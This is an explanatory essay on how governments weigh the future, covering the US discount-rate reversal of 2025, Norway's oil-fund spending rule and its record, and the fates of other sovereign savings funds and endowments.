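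Part of the decision was a deliberate choice between two market rates, bond yields and returns on capital, and officials took the lower one as their standard. The White House economists also argued that the old rates had caused agencies to undervalue long-term benefits. Their main example was a childhood vaccine against the virus that causes most cervical cancer. They valued its benefit at about $4,500 per girl, some 40 years after the injection. That is worth about $2,000 today at 2%, but only $300 at 7%, which could make a cheap and very effective vaccine look like poor value.

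OMB addressed the argument that regulations displace better investments by telling agencies to count that loss as a cost, instead of discounting every benefit at 7%. Suppose a rule costs $100 million, a quarter of which would otherwise have gone into private investment. If each dollar of lost investment is worth $1.50 of consumption, the analyst records the cost as $112.5 million, an eighth more, and then discounts everything at 2%. Discounting at 7% would make a benefit a century away worth 1/120 of its value at 2%, whether or not the rule displaced any investment.

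Cordes made a reasonable case for a somewhat higher rate. The bond average included a long period when the central bank deliberately held yields down, partly by buying government debt. He suggested a default of about 3%, with 2% as a low alternative and 4% or 5% as a high one. He also thought that 1.7% implied more precision than the evidence allowed and that a round 2% would be easier to defend. The final rate was 2%, which met his objection about precision but was still below his suggested default. The difference matters because damage a century away is worth 2.7 times as much at 2% as at 3%.

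### The reversal of 2025

President Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and disbanded the carbon-cost group again that day. On 31 January he signed a second order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025). One clause instructed OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and restore the 2003 version, without giving any argument about interest rates or how much weight the future should get.

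OMB rescinded the 2% circular in February 2025, less than 15 months after issuing it, although the rate was supposed to influence decisions for decades. Febrizio and colleagues note that the circular applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024, but to most final rules only from 1 January 2025, about a month before the rescission.

The change reached routine analysis more slowly. The EPA provides a program called COBRA, which analysts use to estimate the health benefits of cleaner air. On 30 September 2025 the agency told users to enter discount rates of 3% and 7% by hand but left the program's default at 2%, according to *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, by EDGI, a group that monitors federal websites. EDGI also noted that the Biden administration had sought peer review and public comment before lowering the rate, whereas the new administration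 had still sought neither nearly ten months after reversing that decision.

For climate damage, the choice between 2%, 3% and 7% soon became almost irrelevant. On 5 May 2025 Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of OMB's regulatory office, told agencies to consider greenhouse gas emissions only as far as the law plainly required. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*, Clark (2025) expected that agencies would need to put a money value on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. Even where a court required an agency to measure emissions, the agency was not to convert them into dollars. Clark argued that the uncertainties were too great, and listed the choice of discount rate among them.

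Leaving a harm out of a calculation has the same effect as valuing it at zero, and no ordinary discount rate is high enough to do that. Even at 7%, $1 million of damage in ten years is worth about $508,000 today. The guidance therefore went far beyond Stern's best-known critic, Nordhaus, who wanted a carbon price that began at under $5 a tonne of carbon dioxide and rose to about $23 in 2050 and $74 in 2100. The opportunity cost argument does not support the guidance either, because Clark made no provision for investing the money saved on behalf of later generations.

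Clark's office kept the 7% rate for accounting under the deregulation order, which requires agencies to offset the cost of new rules by removing old ones. Agencies assume that most rules last forever. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* gives the example of a rule that costs $200 million a year, with a present value of $2.9 billion at 7%. At 2%, the present value would be $10 billion. The office argues that the choice of rate matters less here, because costs and savings may come in either order and a high rate does not consistently favour either. That is fair, but a high rate does make it easier to offset a permanent cost with a temporary saving.

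The federal government still follows interest rates closely in decisions about its own property. In March, OMB (2026) updated the rates for decisions such as whether to lease or buy a building. These rates do not apply to regulations or to cost-benefit analysis of public investment.

### Courts, states and other governments in 2026

Opponents of a low rate and opponents of a high one have both sued, and both have failed for similar reasons. In 2021 two groups of states, led by Missouri and Louisiana, challenged Biden's interim carbon estimate. A federal judge in Louisiana blocked its use in February 2022 and ordered a return to the earlier rates, but an appeals court suspended the order within five weeks. Appeals courts later dismissed both cases because the states could not show that the estimate itself had harmed them. The Fifth Circuit noted that Biden's order did not require any agency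 to use the figure in a regulation.

Eighteen young people from California made the opposite complaint, arguing that federal discounting unconstitutionally discriminated against children by valuing the present above the future. On 9 April 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that they could not bring the case. According to The Climate Litigation Database's *Genesis B. v. EPA*, the judges saw no evidence that hostility to children had motivated the policy and found the link between discounting and the plaintiffs' injuries too speculative. Adler (2026) observed in *Ninth Circuit Dismisses Kids Climate Case Against Discounting in Cost-Benefit Analysis* that the court did not decide whether such discounting is constitutional. If living children cannot show a sufficient injury, a suit on behalf of people born in 2200 is unlikely to succeed, so the sitting president still largely determines the rate.

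In July 2025 a panel convened by the Department of Energy published a report arguing that the social cost of carbon was too high. Environmental groups sued and won. A Massachusetts court ruled in January 2026 that the panel had broken the law on federal advisory committees, according to Harvard EELP. But the energy secretary had disbanded the panel months earlier, and the ruling was about procedure and did not restore any carbon estimate.

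A larger dispute could make the discount rate matter even less. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public and all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. Health and environmental groups challenged the repeal within days, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* records, and more than 20 states followed in March. Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation* reported in September that a further repeal had laid the legal groundwork for the agency to abandon climate regulation entirely, though the courts might not allow it. If the courts do allow it, the EPA will have few climate rules left to which it could apply a discount rate.

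States can still use carbon costs in their own decisions. Pope (2026) reports in *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?* that the governor of Virginia released an energy plan in October 2026 that refers to the social cost of carbon. But a state that adopts the idea must also choose a number, and using the older federal estimate of $51 a tonne would be a very different commitment to the future from using the later one of $190.

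Other governments did not follow the American reversal. New Zealand kept its 2% starting rate, and Britain lowered its rate in 2026. Part of the explanation may be who gains from a lower rate. British ministers wanted one because it helped them justify railways and housing they hoped to build. In the United States, the 2% rate became associated with regulations that impose costs on energy companies and carmakers, so an administration elected to remove those regulations had a reason to remove the rate too.

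## Norway's oil fund: a spending rule over twenty-five years

A spending rule is easier to check than an appraisal rate. A government that breaks a spending rule has to take money out of an account, while it is hard to tell afterwards whether an appraisal rate changed what a government built. Norway has had a spending rule since 2001. All the state's income from oil and gas goes into a fund that invests abroad, and the government may spend, on average, only the return it expects the fund to earn after inflation. In the OECD's 2026 economic survey of Norway, Blöchliger and Jin put the fund's value at about $370,000 per resident.

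Norway chose the limit with later generations in mind. The IMF's *Enhancing Norway's Fiscal Framework* (2025) describes fairness between generations as an aim of the whole arrangement.

### How the rule works

The limit was originally 4% of the fund's value. In 2017 the government lowered its forecast of the return to 3%, and the limit fell to 3% from the 2018 budget onwards. The fund keeps its real value only if it earns that much after inflation. If it earned 2%, a 3% draw would shrink it by about 1% a year, and little more than a third would be left after a century. Later generations' share therefore depends partly on an honest forecast.

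The rule applies to an adjusted figure, not to the sum that leaves the fund. Officials take the gap between government spending and non-oil revenue, then remove the effects of booms, recessions and one-off events. The Norwegian government's revised budget, *Revidert nasjonalbudsjett 2026* (Regjeringen, 2026), gives the actual transfer for 2026 as NOK 466 billion and the draw that counts under the rule as NOK 579 billion. Most of the difference comes from a change in tax collection that brought two payments into January.

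The 3% is also meant as an average over good and bad years. Governments need to spend more in a recession, and under the rule they should adjust spending gradually if the fund loses value, so they have to spend less than 3% the rest of the time. The Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026* estimates that spending 2.7% in normal times leads to an average of 3% over the long run. For example, three years at 2.7% and one at 3.9% average 3%.

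### The draw since 2001

The table shows each year's draw as a share of the fund's value at the start of the year and as a share of mainland GDP, which excludes oil, gas and shipping. The figures up to 2023 come from the original 2026 budget (Regjeringen, *Nasjonalbudsjettet 2026*), and the later ones come from the revised budget.

| Year | Guideline | Draw as a share of the fund | Draw as a share of mainland GDP |
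|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 4% | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| 2002 | 4% | 4.9% (above) | 2.4% |
| 2003 | 4% | 5.6% (above) | 2.5% |
| 2004 | 4% | 4.6% (above) | 2.7% |
| 2005 | 4% | 4.2% (above) | 2.8% |
| 2006 | 4% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| 2007 | 4% | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| 2008 | 4% | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| 2009 | 4% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| 2010 | 4% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| 2011 | 4% | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| 2012 | 4% | 3.4% | 4.9% |
| 2013 | 4% | 3.3% | 5.3% |
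| 2014 | 4% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| 2015 | 4% | 2.7% | 6.6% |
| 2016 | 4% | 2.7% | 7.5% |
| 2017 | 4% | 2.9% | 7.6% |
| 2018 | 3% | 2.4% | 6.9% |
| 2019 | 3% | 2.8% | 7.5% |
| 2020 | 3% | 3.6% (above) | 11.1% |
| 2021 | 3% | 3.1% (above) | 10.0% |
| 2022 | 3% | 2.6% | 8.9% |
| 2023 | 3% | 2.9% | 9.3% |
| 2024 | 3% | 2.6% | 9.9% |
| 2025 | 3% | 2.6% | 11.6% |
| 2026 | 3% | 2.7% | 12.6% |

Withdrawals from the fund also pay for a larger share of government spending, up from 3% in 2001 to 24% in 2025, according to Blöchliger and Jin.

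For 2026, the government originally proposed a draw equal to 2.8% of the fund, 13.1% of mainland GDP and 26.8% of budget spending. By May, the Ministry of Finance's *Key figures in the Revised National Budget 2026* (2026) put the draw at 2.7% of the fund and 12.6% of GDP. The amount was still about NOK 579 billion, but the percentages fell because the fund was worth more than officials had expected and Norway's statistics office had revised its GDP figures upwards.

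The annual draw exceeded the guideline six times. It averaged 3.5% of the fund while the limit was 4%, and has averaged 2.8% since the limit fell to 3%. Every draw since 2006, including those during the pandemic, has been within the original 4% limit.

The first breach ended because the fund grew. The draw stayed at about NOK 43 billion from 2005 to 2007, while the fund rose from NOK 1,012 billion to NOK 1,783 billion. After the pandemic, by contrast, the draw itself fell by 18% in real terms over two years. But if the fund had not grown since the start of 2020, the 2022 draw would still have been slightly above the limit, at 3.2% of the fund's value.

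Lowering the guideline to 3% required no immediate cut in withdrawals, because the government was already voluntarily drawing less than 3%. In 2015 the 4% guideline allowed NOK 257 billion, and the government drew NOK 172 billion, leaving a third of its allowance in the fund.

### What the rule implies about patience

The Ramsey rule can turn this policy into a rough estimate of pure time preference (δ). Suppose the return is 3%, and take a μ of 1.25 and growth of 1.5% from Freeman and Groom's British figures. Then:

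δ = 3% − 1.25 × 1.5% ≈ 1.1%

At that rate, the wellbeing of people living a century from now counts about a third as much as that of people today. Following a single krone gives the same result. A krone left in the fund for 100 years grows to about 19 kroner. People will then be 4.4 times as rich, so each krone will do them only about a sixth as much good, and the 19 kroner will do about three times as much good as one krone does now. A government that is indifferent between spending the krone and saving it must therefore be giving those later people about a third as much weight as people today.

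A planner with a δ of zero would save more than Norway does. If the fund were the country's only income, payments under the Ramsey rule would grow by 3% divided by 1.25, or 2.4% a year. To allow that growth, the planner could draw only 0.6% of the fund each year, which would have been about NOK 128 billion in 2026. A level draw would imply a δ of 3% if Norwegians had no other income. But they also have wages, which should rise, so 1.1% is a more reasonable estimate of δ.

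That estimate depends on how one treats risk. The fund earns its 3% largely from shares, and part of that return is compensation for the risk that they fall sharply. Freeman and Groom put the risk-free rate at 2%, which lowers δ in the same formula to about 0.1%, the value in the Stern Review. The spending rule is therefore consistent with a δ from Stern's to about twice the official British one, and it would be wrong to cite Norway as having adopted a zero δ.

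The rule preserves capital, which gives every generation the same sum of money. That sum matters less as the country gets richer. If the fund received no more oil revenue and mainland GDP grew by 1.5% a year, a draw worth 12.6% of GDP today would be worth 6% in 50 years and less than 3% in 100. But equal sums are easy to explain, and parties that disagree about what they owe later generations can all accept them.

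### Why the rule has lasted

Governments led by both Labour and the Conservatives have kept the rule, and Blöchliger and Jin report that political acceptance of it is high. This agreement weakens the motive Alesina and Tabellini described, in which a party spends money now because it expects its rivals to spend it later. A party that trusts its rivals to observe the same limit has less to gain from emptying the fund first.

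Negotiations over the 2027 budget show how the parties bargain within the limit. The government proposed drawing NOK 608.4 billion, or 2.7% of the fund (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år*, 2026). As a minority government, it then had to negotiate with four other parties (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Norway Plans to Spend $63.6 Billion from Wealth Fund in 2027*, 2026). The deal added NOK 7.4 billion (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Budsjettavtalen*, 2026), only about 0.03% of the fund.

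Flexibility has also helped the rule last. It is a guideline that parliament endorsed, not a law, so a government can exceed it in a crisis without repealing anything. In 2009, during the financial crisis, the draw rose by 59% after inflation but stayed below 4% of the fund. In 2020 it rose by 53% and exceeded the limit, but returned below it within two years. A strict annual cap would have forced parliament to suspend the rule in 2020, and restoring it might have been hard.

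But flexibility also leaves room for evasion. *Utvalgets pressemelding 2026* (Finanspolitikkutvalget, 2026), a press release from the council that advises on Norway's public finances, criticised the parties' budget deal for 2026. The parties had balanced it partly by using one-off income and reversing more than NOK 5 billion in provisions for losses. The council described these as selective changes to estimates that, in its view, went against the rule's intention. The amount is small compared with a draw of NOK 579 billion, but repeated adjustments like these could weaken the limit even if its wording stayed the same.

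The fund's growth probably mattered more than either agreement or flexibility, because it let governments obey the rule and still announce new spending almost every year. In kroner, the fund was 55 times as large at the start of 2026 as at the start of 2001. Even with the lower limit, the permitted draw rose from about NOK 15 billion to NOK 638 billion. After inflation, the actual draw was nearly 16 times as large.

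In its 2025 budget, the government first proposed drawing NOK 460 billion from the fund. By the middle of 2025 the figure had risen to NOK 542 billion, largely because parliament had increased military support for Ukraine. The draw grew by 18% in kroner but only from 2.5% to 2.7% as a share of the fund, because the fund had grown as well.

The fund's value in kroner has fallen in only two calendar years, by 2.4% in 2002 and 2.8% in 2018. Both times, the government drew more the following year, even after inflation. The rule allows gradual adjustment, so neither increase was necessarily a failure. But the record contains no example of a government cutting ordinary spending because the fund had shrunk.

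Some of the people who made the rule are also still in charge of it. Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister who presented the 2027 budget, was prime minister when Norway adopted the rule. Skjæveland led the working group that developed it, still works at the finance ministry, and wrote the ministry's paper on the rule at 25 (Skjæveland 2026). It is not yet known how strictly politicians and officials who had no part in the original decision will apply the rule.

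### Growing dependence and proposals for a second limit

The rule limits the draw as a share of the fund, not of the economy. Because the fund has grown much faster than the economy, the draw has risen from 1.3% of mainland GDP to 12.6%, even though the rule was never loosened. According to Blöchliger and Jin, Norwegian governments have used the money mostly to expand public programmes rather than to cut taxes, and public spending as a share of mainland GDP is now the highest in the OECD.

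This dependence makes the fund harder to protect. When share prices rise, the rule allows a government to start permanent programmes with gains that may be temporary. When prices fall, people who rely on those programmes have a strong reason to resist cuts. The spending also does not always help later generations. Blöchliger and Jin note that many of Norway's infrastructure projects have low or negative ratios of benefits to costs.

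They recommend adding a limit on the growth of public spending. Sweden, Denmark and Finland set spending ceilings three or four years ahead, while Norway budgets for one year at a time. Under a ceiling, a sudden rise in the fund's value would not automatically make room for new programmes. Opponents of multi-year plans worry that ministries would treat a ceiling as a minimum. The OECD had recommended an expenditure rule before, but Norway did not act on it.

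The advisory council has suggested a different change, tying the draw to the fund's cash income from dividends, interest and rent. This income varies less than market prices, so the budget would be steadier. A strict version would also allow much less spending than the present rule. In the revised budget, interest and dividends are projected at NOK 428 billion in 2026, about a quarter less than the draw. Blöchliger and Jin object that such a limit could prevent the government from running a large enough deficit in a recession.

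The council still wants a thorough review of how governments should apply the rule. The finance ministry has said it may be useful to study other ways of applying it, especially when the fund's value changes sharply. From 2027, the ministry will also calculate the draw differently. These proposals would all keep the aim of preserving the fund's capital, but a lower limit on the draw or on total spending would leave more room for the next bad year.

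### A long fall in the fund's value

The fund has never had a large fall in value. International share prices dropped by about 40% in the financial crisis, but new oil revenue and a weaker krone more than offset the loss in kroner, and the fund was 13% larger in that currency at the start of 2009 than a year earlier.

Oil revenue offers much less protection now. From 2000 to 2009, the money coming in each year averaged more than 20% of the fund's value, compared with about 5% in the 2020s. In 2000 the state's remaining oil and gas was worth more than ten times as much as the fund, but by 2026 the fund was worth five times as much as the oil and gas still in the ground.

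By the middle of March 2026, during the war in the Middle East, the fund had lost nearly NOK 1,200 billion since the start of the year, while higher energy prices and production forecasts had added only about NOK 281 billion to the value of the state's remaining oil and gas. The fund recovered most of the loss by May, so ministers did not have to decide whether to spend less.

The Norwegian government has calculated that if shares fell as they did in 2008 and the fall lasted, applying the 3% limit mechanically would mean cutting the draw by more than NOK 170 billion in the next budget. Spreading the adjustment over three years, the time governments have usually taken to raise spending after the fund grew, would still mean cutting almost NOK 90 billion in the first year, nearly as much as the whole education budget. If shares instead followed their path after 1973, the fund would stay well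 below its present real value for more than 11 years, a period that would include at least two parliamentary elections.

A slower decline would put similar pressure on the rule. Blöchliger and Jin project that, on current policies, the fund will peak in 2033 and the draw will reach about 5.6% of its value by 2040, as oil revenue declines and the population ages. Keeping the draw to 3% would require savings of 0.15% to 0.4% of GDP every year, especially over the next decade.

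A breach might be hard to recognise at first. If the fund lost 30% of its value and the government kept spending the same amount, spending would rise from 2.7% of the fund to 3.9%. The rule allows the government to bring spending back down gradually over several years, so a government that did not intend to make the cuts could claim for some time to be following the rule.

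## Other funds and endowments meant to last for generations

A fall in the value of its fund has never forced Norway's government to cut ordinary spending. Governments elsewhere set up savings funds with similar aims and then faced banking crises, falling oil prices or exhausted mines. Some stopped paying in, some took money out in an emergency, some loosened the rules, and some lost the money through bad investments.

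| Fund and date | Founding rule | What happened | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiribati, 1956 | A levy on phosphate goes into a reserve | Survived the end of mining in 1979 | None so far |
| Nauru, from the 1960s | Phosphate royalties go into trust | Lost most of more than A$1 billion by the early 2000s | Bad investment |
| Alaska, 1976 | At least 25% of mineral royalties go in, and nobody may spend the principal | Earnings have helped to pay for state government since 2018 | Loosened rule |
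| Alberta, 1976 | 30% of oil and gas revenue goes in | Deposits halved, then ended in 1987 | Stopped deposits |
| Chad, 1999 | 10% of oil royalties and dividends go in | Abolished in January 2006 | Emergency withdrawal |
| Ireland, 2001 | 1% of national income goes in each year, with no withdrawals before 2025 | €20.7 billion went into banks in 2009–11 | Emergency withdrawal |
| New Zealand, 2001 | Yearly contributions, with no withdrawals before 2020 | No contributions from 2009 to 2017 | Stopped deposits |

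### Alaska and Alberta

Alaska and the Canadian province of Alberta each founded an oil fund in 1976. Alaskans wrote theirs into the state constitution, which requires the state to pay in at least a quarter of its mineral royalties and forbids it to spend the principal. According to *Wielechowski v. State* (Winfree, 2017), a ruling of the state's Supreme Court, Governor Jay Hammond proposed the fund because he believed that income from non-renewable resources belonged to future Alaskans as well as living ones.

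Alberta set its fund's deposits by ordinary law. The government halved the fund's 30% share of resource revenue in the early 1980s and ended regular deposits in 1987, after oil prices had collapsed. The *2017 Resource Governance Index*, which scores how openly and carefully governments run such funds, gave Alberta's 88 points out of 100 and Norway's 90, so management doesn't explain why Norway's fund was worth $927 billion and Alberta's $17.9 billion.

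Alaska still pays into its fund. It deposited $535 million in the year to June 2026, when the fund held $91.9 billion, according to APFC (2026), the state corporation that manages it. Alberta also spent its fund's investment income for many years, so deposits do not explain the whole difference between the two funds. Still, to stop the deposits, an Alaskan governor would have had to persuade voters to amend the constitution, while Alberta's ministers needed only a majority in the legislature.

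Alaska's constitution does not protect the fund's income in the way it protects the principal. Since 1982 the state has used part of that income to pay every eligible resident a yearly dividend, which gives living Alaskans a reason to defend the fund. When the government asked voters in 1999 whether it could spend some of the earnings on public services, 84% said no.

Then oil revenue collapsed. In 2016 the legislature approved about $1.36 billion for dividends and Governor Bill Walker vetoed almost half of it, so each resident received $1,022. One serving and two former legislators sued and lost. Winfree explained that the 1976 amendment reserved the money going into the fund but not the income it earned, so the dividend has to compete with other state spending every year.

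The veto disappointed living Alaskans, but the $666 million they did not receive stayed in the fund's earnings reserve, so later Alaskans lost nothing. The Associated Press (2017) reported that Walker called the cut necessary to ensure future dividends.

A more important change came in 2018, when Alaska began using the fund's earnings to run the state government. *Alaska taps cherished oil fund to pay state expenses* (Rosen, 2018) described this as long taboo. *Conference CS for Senate Bill No. 26* (Alaska Legislature, 2018) capped the yearly draw at 5.25% of the fund's average value over five of the previous six years. The cap was set to fall to 5% in July 2021, according to committee minutes (Alaska Legislature, 2018). *Alaska Legislature passes landmark bill spending Permanent Fund* (Brooks, 2018) reported that analysts had advised 4.5% and that one test found a 30% chance of the earnings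 reserve running out.

In practice the draw has been close to the analysts' figure, because the rule uses an average of the fund's value over past years, which is lower than its current value when the fund is growing. The state drew $3.8 billion in the year to June 2026, about 4.5% of the $85.1 billion that APFC reported at the start of that year. If the fund stopped growing, the rule would allow the full 5%.

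A later legislature could also ignore the cap. APFC (2025) warned that a simple majority can spend the earnings reserve, and that more than 60% of the state budget now relies on the fund. In Norway the figure is 24%. In June 2026 the reserve held $10.6 billion of realised earnings after the next draw was set aside, enough for fewer than three more draws of the same size if the investments produced no new income. Once the reserve ran out, Alaskans would have to cut services, raise taxes or amend the constitution to reach the principal.

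Inflation can also erode the principal's value without any breach of the constitution, which protects only the dollar amount. Legislators can offset this by moving earnings into the principal. Doing so for the year to June 2026 would have taken about $1.5 billion, but they approved no transfer. The money stayed in the reserve, where a majority of legislators can spend it. At 2.5% inflation, a principal that received neither transfers nor deposits would lose more than 90% of its purchasing power in a century.

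The trustees want to merge the two accounts. APFC expects this would protect the fund from inflation automatically and extend constitutional protection to 95% of it. The governor-elect, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, intends to seek an amendment. Keithley (2026), in *The Friday column| The fiscal amendment*, objects that a single account would secure the government's revenue but not the dividend, and wants the amendment to also guarantee the dividend and cap spending. Alaskans may therefore have to settle how to share the draw among those living now before they can strengthen protection for later generations.

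### Suspended contributions and emergency withdrawals

Stopping deposits is politically easier than making withdrawals, because nobody loses money that is already in the fund. New Zealand set up its superannuation fund to help pay for future pensions. A National-led government suspended contributions in 2009, when the financial crisis had pushed the budget into deficit, and a Labour-led one resumed them in 2017. The suspension was legal because the founding Act let ministers contribute less than its formula required if they explained why. The money already in the fund stayed invested and more than doubled in value.

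The government would have had to borrow to keep contributing. The borrowing would probably have made money, because share prices rose strongly over those years. But a government that borrows to buy shares makes no sacrifice for its successors, because it leaves them a debt as large as the asset and takes a risk on their behalf. A fund's growth is therefore poor evidence of saving unless we also count the government's debts.

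Ireland's parliament barred withdrawals from its pension reserve from 2001 until 2025. In 2009, eight years into the ban, it passed an ordinary Act overriding it, and the government put €7 billion from the reserve into the country's two largest banks. The total reached €20.7 billion by the end of 2011.

Chad's fund had outside protection. The World Bank helped finance an oil pipeline on condition that Chad reserve 10% of its royalties and dividends for future generations. In January 2006 the government, short of money and facing rebels, abolished the fund and allowed itself to spend more of the oil revenue on security. The World Bank suspended its loans, but it had little left to withhold because Chad's oil was already flowing. Within months it agreed to a new arrangement that did not restore the fund.

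During the pandemic, 24 governments withdrew $137 billion from sovereign funds in the second quarter of 2020, according to *Global governments smash sovereign fund piggy banks for crisis money* (Investment News, 2020). More than a third of sovereign funds faced withdrawals in 2020, according to a survey by the investment company Invesco, reported in *Regional sovereign funds backed local economies amid pandemic, Invesco says* (The National, 2021). Many of these withdrawals broke no promise, because governments keep liquidity funds for such emergencies, and 78% of those funds faced withdrawals.

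Long-term savings were better protected where a government also had an emergency fund. The Natural Resource Governance Institute's *How Have Governments of Resource-Rich Countries Used Their Sovereign Wealth Funds* reported during the crisis that Ghana had taken $200 million from its stabilisation fund and nothing from its heritage fund. Kuwait had used other reserves and left its $530 billion Future Generations Fund alone, because the law restricted withdrawals. The institute expected that Kuwait might have to reconsider those restrictions once the other reserves ran out.

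Officials can empty a fund in good years as well as in a crisis. The institute notes that this happened to large funds in Algeria, Nigeria and Venezuela, which left those countries with little when oil prices fell.

### When a withdrawal is sound policy

A country in crisis may be poorer than the generations it is saving for, so someone who gives those generations full weight could still favour a withdrawal. The Ramsey rule indicates how bad the crisis must be. Suppose consumption per person falls by 20%, but in 30 years will be as high as if it had grown by 1.5% a year from its pre-crisis level. With δ at zero and a μ of 1.25, a euro spent now does 2.3 times as much good as a euro spent then. But a euro left in a fund that earns 3% a year will have grown to €2.43, so it is still slightly better to wait. If consumption falls by 30%, a euro does 2.7 times as much good now, so it is better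 to spend it.

Few recessions are that deep, and Ireland's was not. The better defence of the Irish withdrawal is that borrowing the money instead would have cost more. By late 2010, investors wanted about 9% a year to lend to Ireland for ten years, far more than the reserve was likely to earn. If the government was going to rescue the banks anyway, using the reserve spared later taxpayers some of that high-interest debt. The state also recovered much of the money when it sold its bank shares. Whether it should have protected the banks' creditors so fully is a separate question.

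The same reasoning applies to founding a fund. A government that pays 8% on its debts and earns 5% on its savings makes its successors poorer every year. *How "Premature Funds" Can Leave Countries Poorer*, a 2018 post by Andrew Bauer and David Mihalyi on the IMF's public finance blog, makes this argument.

A country with good credit can borrow for less than its fund earns. Qatar borrowed $7.6 billion in 2020 while holding about $300 billion, which may have been sensible even for an impatient government. The institute found that some other governments made drastic cuts, including to health care and education, even though they had funds they could have used. Children who miss a year of school also belong to a later generation, and they might have gained more from the lessons than from a slightly larger fund.

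A government's later actions are some evidence of its motives. New Zealand resumed its contributions, and Ireland started a new long-term savings fund in 2024. Alberta made occasional deposits after 1987 but never restored a fixed share, even when oil prices were high.

### Two phosphate islands

The small Pacific countries of Nauru and Kiribati saved part of their income from phosphate mining. Nauru's trust held more than A$1 billion around 1990. The country's governments and advisers invested in overseas property, an airline and a failed London musical, and borrowed heavily as mining declined. By 2004 creditors were seizing the remaining buildings. No spending rule would have prevented this, because most of the damage came from investments and debts.

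The British colonial administration founded Kiribati's reserve in 1956. Phosphate mining ended in 1979, the year of independence, and the reserve has since grown to more than A$1 billion. Governments drew on it enough in the 2000s to reduce its real value per person, but they kept most of it in ordinary foreign shares and bonds and never emptied it. The two islands had similar wealth and equally small political classes, so neither the resource nor the size of the country decided the outcome. With only two cases, we can conclude little more than that ordinary investments helped.

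### How often governments break their own rules

These cases are well known partly because they are dramatic. *How Did Fiscal Rules Hold Up in the Commodity Price Crash?* (Mihalyi and Fernández, 2018) covers a broader set of 34 resource-rich countries with fiscal rules in 2015 and 2016, just after commodity prices had fallen sharply. Only six followed their rules in both years. Four suspended them, five changed them in time to comply, seven broke them and then changed them, and nine simply broke them. Peru used an escape clause written into its rule, and two countries had only just adopted theirs.

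Even among the six successes, some were easy. Liberia had a debt limit of 60% of GDP and debts of about 45%. Botswana sells diamonds, which had risen in price. Indonesia got only about a tenth of its revenue from oil. Malaysia met its debt limit by leaving large liabilities out of the official figure. Norway's rule required little adjustment. The remaining success is Colombia, whose rule allowed a larger deficit when oil prices and the economy were weak.

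This count covers limits on deficits, debt, spending and revenue. Mihalyi and Fernández left out most rules on paying into or drawing from a fund, because a government can obey those and borrow the same amount elsewhere. The results therefore show how governments treat fiscal promises in a slump. They are indirect evidence about savings funds, which governments may treat less harshly. An earlier worldwide IMF review, which also covered calmer years, found that governments complied about 60% of the time.

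It is also unclear whether the rules cause prudence. Mihalyi and Fernández cite an analysis of 30 papers in which countries with fiscal rules had smaller deficits, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when researchers compared similar countries. Well-governed countries are more likely both to adopt a rule and to behave carefully without one.

Fund histories also have a selection problem, because researchers can study only the funds that publish accounts, and the worst-run funds seldom do. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, reported on a survey of 22 resource funds in which half were too opaque to study. The *2017 Resource Governance Index* names ten countries, including Chad and Nigeria, whose funds disclose so little that outsiders cannot tell how much mismanagement may have cost.

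Most funds are also young. *Natural Resource Funds and Their Stabilization Function* (Dymitrowska, 2026) finds that more than half of all savings funds date from 2005 or later, and over 70% of those from after 2010. A fund founded in 2011 has existed for about half a generation. According to the same review, studies of whether resource funds steady their countries' economies reach no common conclusion, and steadying an economy for a few years is a much easier test than saving for a century.

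### Which legal protections made a difference

Constitutional protection of principal has the best record. Alaska's has held for 50 years, and the Natural Resource Governance Institute found in 2020 that strict rules kept most of the large North American resource funds closed even during the pandemic. This protection still depends on voters' support. In 2012 Alabama's governor and legislature wanted $437 million from the state's oil and gas trust to fill a budget gap. They needed the voters' approval and got it, and the state then committed to repaying the money.

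In November 2026, without any emergency, Minnesota voters loosened the payout rule for the state's permanent school fund. The larger payouts are worth about $1 million a year each to the Minneapolis and St Paul schools (Dernbach, 2026, *Minnesota voters approve school funding boost without raising taxes*). The old rule let schools have only interest and dividends, roughly 2.5% of a $2.3 billion fund, according to *What Constitutional Amendment?* (Indivisible Twin Cities, 2026), a post urging people to vote for the change. The fund had grown by nearly 8% a year over the previous decade.

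On those figures, the old rule favoured later pupils over present ones, and a moderate increase makes their shares more equal. But the ballot question mentioned more money for schools and no rise in income or property taxes, and left out any effect on later payments. Voters who would have refused to take money from their grandchildren might not have noticed that they were choosing between present and later pupils.

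Requiring a large majority can backfire. Alaska keeps a second reserve for bad years, and spending from it requires a three-quarters vote in each house. Dave Donley, a former Republican state senator, argued that this made withdrawals more common, because the majority also had to fund the minority's projects to win its votes.

Governments in Ireland, Alberta and Chad easily overrode ordinary laws, while Norway and Botswana kept rules that were never in legislation. Mihalyi and Fernández found no clear advantage in putting a rule into law, and no country in their sample complied with rules set by a regional body such as a currency union. In Norway and Botswana the rule depended on agreement among the parties, and a law may add little where parties agree. Alaska's constitution seems to matter because agreement there is weak. The state's politicians have fought over the fund's income for decades,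 but the constitution still prevents them from spending the principal.

### Endowments and Tobin's rule

Private endowments have tried to treat generations equally as a matter of routine. In *What Is Permanent Endowment Income?* (1974), the Yale economist James Tobin argued that a university's trustees should have no time preference between generations. He treated the university as immortal and defined the right level of spending as the amount its trustees could keep up forever.

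Tobin's rule, like Norway's, is meant to give every generation an equal share, so it lets the living spend more than the Ramsey rule would with δ at zero. If an endowment earns 5% a year after inflation, its trustees can spend 5% of it each year under Tobin's rule.

Each year, American universities typically spend 4–5% of their endowment's average value over the previous several years. The lower figure leaves room for university costs to rise faster than other prices, as they tend to do. If costs outpace inflation by one percentage point, an endowment that earns 5% after inflation can spend only 4% and still pay for the same number of professors in a century.

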